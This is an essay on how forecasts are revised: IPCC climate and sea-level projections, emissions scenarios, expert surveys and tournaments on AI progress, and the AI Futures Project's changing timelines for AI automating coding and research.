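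Even with the new method, researchers who study floods or crops can download the models' results, average them with the hot models included, and get more warming than the IPCC expects. The IPCC partly avoids this problem by reporting many effects for a given amount of warming, such as 2°C, instead of for a given year. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but it may still be a good guide to conditions at that level of warming.

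### Adding rapid ice loss to sea-level projections

The IPCC's fourth report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres for the 2090s across all its emissions scenarios. These early projections could have been far too low because they excluded any future speeding up of the ice sheets' flow into the sea, which the IPCC thought published models could not yet calculate. The IPCC disclosed this in the summary and noted that faster flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures, or more. But the main table stopped at 59 centimetres, so a planner who took that as the worst case made no allowance for faster ice flow, the largest risk.

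Later IPCC reports included more of the ice loss. The table gives each report's range for high emissions, though the baselines and exact definitions differ slightly.

| Report | Rise by about 2100 | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 26–59 cm | Left out |
| Fifth (2013) | 52–98 cm | Included, except for a collapse of parts of Antarctica |
| Special report on oceans and ice (2019) | 61–110 cm | Higher estimate for Antarctica |
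| Sixth (2021) | 63–101 cm | Included, with ice cliffs in a separate case |

The separate case in the last row goes back to 2016, when Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a new model of Antarctica. Floating ice shelves hold back many of Antarctica's glaciers. In the model, meltwater breaks up the shelves and leaves tall ice cliffs at the sea's edge. A cliff that rises more than about 100 metres above the water collapses under its own weight and exposes another behind it, so the ice sheet retreats quickly. With high emissions, Antarctica alone adds more than a metre to sea level by 2100 in the model.

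In January 2017, partly in response to this work, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and other federal agencies raised their highest scenario for sea-level rise by 2100 from 2 metres to 2.5 metres, which they labelled "extreme". They put the chance of exceeding 2.5 metres at about 0.1% even with very high emissions, but warned that the new findings about Antarctica might mean this figure was too low.

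Later research lowered the worst case. Past sea levels had been the main evidence for collapsing ice cliffs, but in 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that a model could reproduce those levels without them. In 2021 DeConto's own team cut its central estimate of Antarctica's contribution under high emissions to about 34 centimetres by 2100. The American agencies withdrew their 2.5-metre scenario in 2022 and returned to a maximum of 2 metres. California had told coastal planners in 2018 to consider about 3 metres of sea-level rise for the most critical projects, and reduced its highest figure to about 2 metres in 2024.

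The agencies' scenario was an over-correction, since they raised their upper limit because of one new mechanism and lowered it five years later. The mistake did little harm to anyone who used the scenario only to test whether a power station could survive an extreme rise, but it was expensive for anyone who built to withstand that rise. The IPCC's likely range moved by only about 10 centimetres between 2013 and 2021. The IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, but it had low confidence in that projection and kept it out of the likely range. This gave cautious planners a worst case without changing the range that other planners used.

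The IPCC's slower pace left planners after 2007 waiting six years for a main range that included faster ice flow. The question of ice cliffs is also still open. Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues found in 2024 that Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, would probably not retreat through ice-cliff collapse before 2100, but that doesn't settle what other glaciers will do or what will happen after 2100.

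### A lower ceiling for emissions

Climate models also need a path of future emissions, and the highest of the new paths for the seventh report is much lower than its predecessors. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of four generations through the same simple climate model, so that any difference came from emissions alone. The three older scenarios gave 4.6°C to 4.9°C of warming in 2100, and the new one gave 3.3°C. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes in the new scenario and about 126 billion in the one it replaces, SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

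Van Vuuren and colleagues call the old upper limit implausible because of cheaper renewable power, new climate policies and recent emissions. Utrecht University explains that emissions have followed a middle path for years, which by itself lowers a projection that starts from today.

Only part of the drop in expected warming is due to policy and technology. The new medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, has 1.7°C less warming than the old high one. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the medium scenario with the average of older scenarios that assumed no new climate policy, which had about 3.5°C of warming. On that basis, policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C. The other 1°C was never likely to happen, because RCP8.5 was near the top of its range from the start. The researchers accept that nobody can know what emissions would have been without these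 changes, but two outside estimates support the 3.5°C figure. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, the IEA expected 3.5°C and the research group Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C.

When Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, researchers had already designed the scenarios for the sixth report, and modelling centres spent the next few years running them. The top of the range therefore barely moved for two decades and then fell by more than 1°C in one step. The IPCC could not have fixed this alone because, as McSweeney and colleagues point out, it does not develop or control the scenarios.

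Some climate scientists still want very high emissions scenarios. RealClimate argues that modellers need them to find tipping points and to learn what a world 3°C or 4°C warmer would be like. A climate model responds only to the emissions, so an implausible assumption about coal use does not invalidate the model's physics.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longtime critic of the use of RCP8.5, objected to a *New York Times* article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) accuses them of using the new scenarios to "smuggle" RCP8.5 back into the debate, and complains that they call the scenarios "forecasts". In another article, he notes that the medium scenario, which reaches about 3°C of warming in 2100, is warmer than other projections of current policy. He suggests 2.3°C to 3.0°C as a reference range and treats the high scenario as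 purely exploratory.

Pielke is right about the word "forecasts". Van Vuuren and colleagues write that even the medium scenario is not the most likely future, and readers mistook RCP8.5 for exactly that. But a lower ceiling for emissions doesn't rule out very high warming, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Hausfather estimates that the medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. In the high scenario, warming by 2150 roughly matches the old RCP8.5 figure for 2100, so anyone discussing that result needs to give the date.

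The bottom of the range has also moved, with much less argument. The lowest new scenario allows about 310 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2024 to 2100, compared with about 110 billion in the old one, because emissions did not start falling quickly in 2020 as the old scenario assumed. Warming in the new scenario peaks at around 1.8°C before falling towards 1.5°C.

The new scenarios will also be less out of date than the last set when governments read the results. They match actual emissions up to 2023 and diverge only after 2025. If the physical science volume appears in spring 2028, a little over two years of the projected paths will therefore have passed.

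## Asking experts again, in surveys and tournaments on AI

The IPCC could give its hottest models less weight because it had decades of measured temperatures to compare them with. Nobody has an equivalent record for human-level AI, so for most of the past decade forecasting organisations have repeatedly asked people who know the field. This is a kind of number update, since only the answers change between rounds. But the respondents' models are in their heads, so nobody can rerun them with corrected inputs to find out why they failed.

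### Four ways of asking

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. It has run the survey four times, each time with a new sample and nearly the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters (the people with the best records in earlier tournaments) and experts on threats to humanity, and encouraged them to change each other's minds. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends its members new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

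Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and change it at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the site's Community Prediction as a "wisdom of crowds" figure that combines the forecasts of all its users.

| Instrument | Who answers | When | How a forecast gets revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Published AI researchers | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | A new sample answers the old questions |
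| Persuasion tournament | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | 2022 | No revision after October 2022 |
| LEAP | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public | Monthly since mid-2025 | The same people answer some questions again |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Continuously | Each forecaster changes their own figure |

Metaculus also lets AI systems compete. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems were statistically tied that summer. If AI systems can match professionals, an organiser could ask the systems the same question every day at little cost, whereas LEAP's experts already spend a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey.

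### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
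|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

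Wording made a much larger difference than the events of those fourteen months. In 2023 the date given for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents with a settled view of AI progress should not give such different answers, so many probably had no settled view and formed one from the wording of the question. The field review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to be sampled.

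The form of the question can also matter. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance at set numbers of years from now. Turning these answers into a single curve takes several judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three researchers give 50% dates of 2035, 2045 and 2120, so that the middle date is 2045. If the first gives a 75% chance by 2045, the second 50% and the third 5%, their average chance by 2045 is 43%, so an analyst who averages chances will report a 50% date later than 2045.

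The 13-year shift is too large and too well timed to dismiss, but nobody can tell how much of it came from people changing their minds, because each survey draws a new sample. AI Impacts recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem in about 2054, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast looked decades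 too late within weeks of its publication. A survey that takes 21 months to publish is poorly suited to a field that can change this much in a year.

### The 2022 tournament against the outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

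| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but the same improvement in language models produced all of them, so the real weight of the evidence is much closer to the ratio for a single question.

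Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that continued the trend.

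The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The scores three years later did not resolve the disagreement either, because the correlation between accuracy and estimates of risk was close to zero for every threat.

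That result is less surprising than it looks, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and a person can be right that AI will learn mathematics quickly and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous. But it means that nobody can dismiss either the worried or the unworried by pointing to their record. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

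### Did forecasters of 2025 and 2026 expect too much or too little?

Two later assessments seem to disagree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, some of which were too high. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, looked at 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

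The forecasts that Epoch AI scored came from a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
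| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overshot on two of the seven questions, got two about right and undershot on three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did. Their worst miss was on revenue. Respondents' ranges were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual figure, but only 58% of those for revenue did, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

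Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found more one-sided errors. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion that July. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

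Most of the disagreement comes from who made the forecasts. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of those who worked in AI had done so for five years or less. LEAP chose its experts for their standing, including highly cited scientists and prominent economists. On FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd gave a lower figure for a date a year further off, and his forecast was still higher than those of most of LEAP's panel. Both scorings use nearly the same result for the end of 2025, which matched the forecast of AI Digest's respondents and was far above the forecast of LEAP's panel.

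The rest comes from timing, because Epoch AI stopped at the end of 2025 and the FrontierMath score more than doubled in the following nine months. Even someone who was exactly right about 2025 could easily have missed that. Test scores tend to follow an S-curve, so it helps to look at the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the best score was 2%, or odds of about 1 to 49. By December 2025 the odds had grown about 34-fold. Growth at the same rate for nine more months gives 89%, close to the 94% that AI reached. A straight line through the same two percentages gives only 67%.

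However, the method's result depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 24% in December 2024, within a month of the test's release. Measured from that score, the odds only doubled over the next year, and the same calculation gives 55% for September 2026. A careful forecaster at the end of 2025 could have defended either figure.

The o3 result also caused the clearest over-correction in these data. The median AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual score before the o3 result and about 10% above it afterwards, which gives a b of −0.25 in the regression of errors on revisions. Respondents raised their forecasts by a third more than they should have, but the new forecast was still much closer than the old one.

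### What changed after the misses

AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical so that the answers remain comparable, and has mainly changed the number of people it asks. FRI changed its approach more between its tournament and LEAP. The tournament's forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and participants never got an official chance to revise them. LEAP's members can revise theirs, and because many of the same people answer each time, FRI can see who changed their mind. LEAP also asks for low, middle and high figures for most quantities and collects written reasons, so readers can check how much uncertainty there is around a median. On average, half of the variation in its forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

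In exchange, LEAP gave up months of debate between members who disagree, and questions on subjects other than AI. Despite its good design, it also worded a question badly. Its first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panellists what their fellow members would say in 2030. A panellist who gave rapid progress only a 10% chance could have answered 23%, by expecting 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% to choose it if it did not. A critic pointed out the problem, and FRI revised the report.

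The first repeated question came in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, covers 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity.

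| Group | Average in mid-2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had made the larger errors about AI in 2022, moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap between the two groups. A group that takes its own record seriously should respond this way. But individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by as much.

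In the same survey, FRI asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100 and that most of the panel agrees it has, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore only 40%. Joining the experts' other answers with a straight line puts the 50% point at around 2057. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 for a harder milestone that includes physical work. The difference comes more from who answered and how FRI asked the question than from anything about AI. It is also small compared with the gap with forecasters who model AI's effect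 on its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), for example, expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often forecast the midpoint between the two. By the end of the year he had switched to the faster trend, and he found that his later forecasts were more accurate. The midpoint was reasonable at first, but each new result on the faster trend was a reason to forecast closer to that trend.

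### Do the revisions keep going the same way?

The record of forecast dates for human-level AI is too short and too mixed to show a run of revisions in the same direction, which would signal under-correction. On the question about tasks, AI Impacts' respondents moved the date one year earlier and then 13 years earlier, but two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance. On the question about occupations, they moved the date roughly three decades later and then almost five decades earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 narrower milestones and later for the other 11.

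Many individual forecasters who publish their own dates also moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. A forecaster who always reacted too little to steady progress would not have moved back and forth like this. Some may instead have overreacted to the latest few models. FRI gives no earlier LEAP figures for its 2050 and 2047 medians, so those medians aren't evidence of revision.

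Short-term forecasts show stronger signs of under-correction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how many hours they take a human expert. In the spring survey, LEAP told its experts that the record was 1.5 hours. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

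The forecast implied that the figure would double about every seven months, roughly its average pace between 2019 and 2024. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answer, 3.5 hours. By then everyone on the panel could have known that AI had exceeded their 2025 forecasts in mathematics and programming. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked on track in October. As with the IEA's solar projections, the panel seems to have accepted the new starting point but kept an old growth rate. This is only one question, though, and one unusually strong model can make any forecast look too slow for a while.

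### The forecasts that held up

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. Studies of employment among young workers have had mixed results, but none has found a broad collapse in jobs.

It would therefore be a mistake to respond to the benchmark misses by moving every AI forecast earlier. Test questions usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks, unlike research on a large codebase, give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. A model can learn to do nearly everything on a test without learning the parts of a job that the test leaves out. Public concern also grew far more slowly than AI Digest's respondents expected, though it depends on much more than what AI can do.

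Forecasters sometimes overestimate new technology, too. In the 2022 tournament, they expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Applying a general rule that technology moves faster than people think would have made these forecasts worse.

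The caution has limits, because revenue measures economic use rather than test performance. Forecasters underestimated it as much as anything else. Most of the LEAP panel also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. These results are compatible with an unchanged economy because the sums are still small. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of American GDP, so it could double again without visibly affecting growth.

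A forecast of no large effect is also easy to get right for a time, even if a large effect comes later. The tournament's no-change rule did well for the same reason, but it would have failed badly on the Mathematical Olympiad. Correct forecasts about GDP in 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that AI takes time to spread through the economy, but much weaker evidence about 2030, when the panel's median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States.

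## Replacing the model, in forecasts of AI timelines

Unlike survey respondents, the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, publishes its model, along with each author's preferred settings and own forecast dates. When its AI timelines change, outsiders can check whether the authors had new data, changed a setting, rebuilt the model or began answering a different question, all of which have happened since April 2025.

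The group's forecasts now use three milestones. At the coder milestone, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the researcher milestone, it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. At the expert milestone, AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, the group's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

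### A scenario set in the most likely year

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, with numerical forecasts in the appendices, in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They called the scenario their best guess and said they aimed for "predictive accuracy", but also described it as one of many possible futures. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland recalls giving one element of the plot, the kind of goals the AIs acquire, a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

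AI 2027 used 2027 because that was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%.

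The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with a new median. For Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, that comparison makes a delay of about two and a half years look like three and a half. The medians for AGI moved as follows.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
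|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than Lifland had expected |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the group's own model |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The finished *AI 2027* model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, for Lifland |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | New data and new settings |

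### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main targets was a model that extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1, and the infinite series adds up to 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). AI would then reach tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whatever length it started from, so the measurements of current AI had little influence on the date.

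Growth in how long AI can work on its own could still speed up. An AI that can work reliably for a year may need few new skills to work reliably for two. But nobody has enough data to say how much less time each doubling should take than the last, so any figure is a guess, and a date that a model calculates from it depends mostly on that guess.

titotal also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge the error, which affected how the forecast looked later. Measured against the faulty graph, the task lengths AI could handle had grown at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Measured against a central run of the model itself, they had grown at 1.04 times that pace. Lifland moved his AGI median back by two years in July 2025, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence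 that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

Lifland had also allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. In April 2025 the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. He published his own forecast of 2030 alongside them, because the framework might be poor or leave something out. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's dates. This was a sensible use of judgement, and publishing both forecasts let him state the size of his adjustment.

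### A new model with later dates

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which moved its forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later. The date moved mainly because the group changed its method, now assuming that AI would speed up AI research less while it could do only part of the work.

The new model also forecasts a coder milestone that is slightly easier to reach than the old model's superhuman coder. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so the change in the published dates understates how much the forecasters lowered their estimate of the speed of AI progress.

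A changed question can also make a revision look larger than it is. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a rough guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when a developer could afford it. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040, partly because she now thought that training might need less computing power, and partly because she had lowered the threshold to AI that could automate AI research.

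Lifland did not adopt the new model's dates either. In January 2026 his median for the coder milestone was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's forecast of progress after the coder milestone was too slow because it left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy.

### Grading the old forecast

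In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, for instance, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

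They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario has AI fully automating coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, getting there would take 32 months, until December 2027. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2028.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and at 84% the 21 months become 25. They explain why they prefer the category figures, but the choice moves the date by about seven months. The predictions also overlap, since one strong coding model raises test scores, revenue and the usefulness of AI in research.

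By August the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%. New data accounted for some of the rise, but they had also removed some old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had been too high for SWE-bench. They could have shown the effect of new data alone by grading the predictions with and without the ones they had removed.

### Faster growth and an easier target in April 2026

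The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The authors kept the same model but added three new AI systems to the data and switched to a new version of METR's measurements, in which task lengths had grown faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland then cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

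Kokotajlo also changed a setting that no measurement could determine. He had thought that to reach the coder milestone, AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the required task length to one year.

A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Lowering the required task length from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂(3)), or a little over six months at his new doubling time. About 10.4 doublings separate 1.5-hour tasks, roughly the record that spring, from a working year of 2,000 hours. Shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings the forecast forward by almost 16 months. The group's model allows growth to speed up, so the actual effects were smaller, but most of the revision probably came from changing the growth rate, for which the group had data. The IEA repeatedly failed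 to make this kind of change in its solar power forecasts.

The forecasters also noted that some researchers they respected at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner, but they gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

### Three methods in August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to depend less on task lengths because it is unclear which task length, if any, would correspond to the coder milestone. They added two other ways of estimating the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and each author chose how to weight the three.

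Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus one, and the authors assume that this part grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the coder milestone. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the milestone in about May 2028. Other inputs that the authors considered give quite different dates.

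| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported a rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which gives a doubling time of two months. This was lengthened to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was unusually far above its trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

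The authors noted that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning at the coder milestone. They expected revenue growth to slow, and for the near term assumed that revenue would multiply by five to seven each year rather than by ten.

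Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave nearly the same date. It should have reassured him less than it did, because he supplied the guesses for each method, and his belief about when AI will automate coding could easily have influenced all three sets. As with the IPCC's lines of evidence on climate sensitivity, agreement counts for less when the estimates share a source. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results.

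The dates moved only slightly earlier in August, and the authors said they were somewhat more confident in them. Lifland again moved his own date later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than before. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of the coder milestone by January 2030 was too confident and gave 60% instead. Both adjusted towards later dates, although an undiscovered mistake can just as easily make a forecast too late.

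### A different question

The August update also changed what the dates mean. The forecasters realised that they had never agreed whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if companies and governments did nothing to slow AI down. Their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. From then on, they assumed in every forecast that development would go as fast as was technically feasible.

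In the water board's terms, this turned the forecast into something closer to a projection. Suppose an author gives the researcher milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance that regulation or a voluntary pause would delay it past that date. The overall chance of reaching it by then is 35%. Readers who compare dates from before and after August may mistake the new assumption for a change of mind, and the published documents don't show how large the effect is for each author.

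The assumption also became more doubtful soon afterwards. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The largest revision came less than three months after the August update, mainly because of a single report. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, looked at data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

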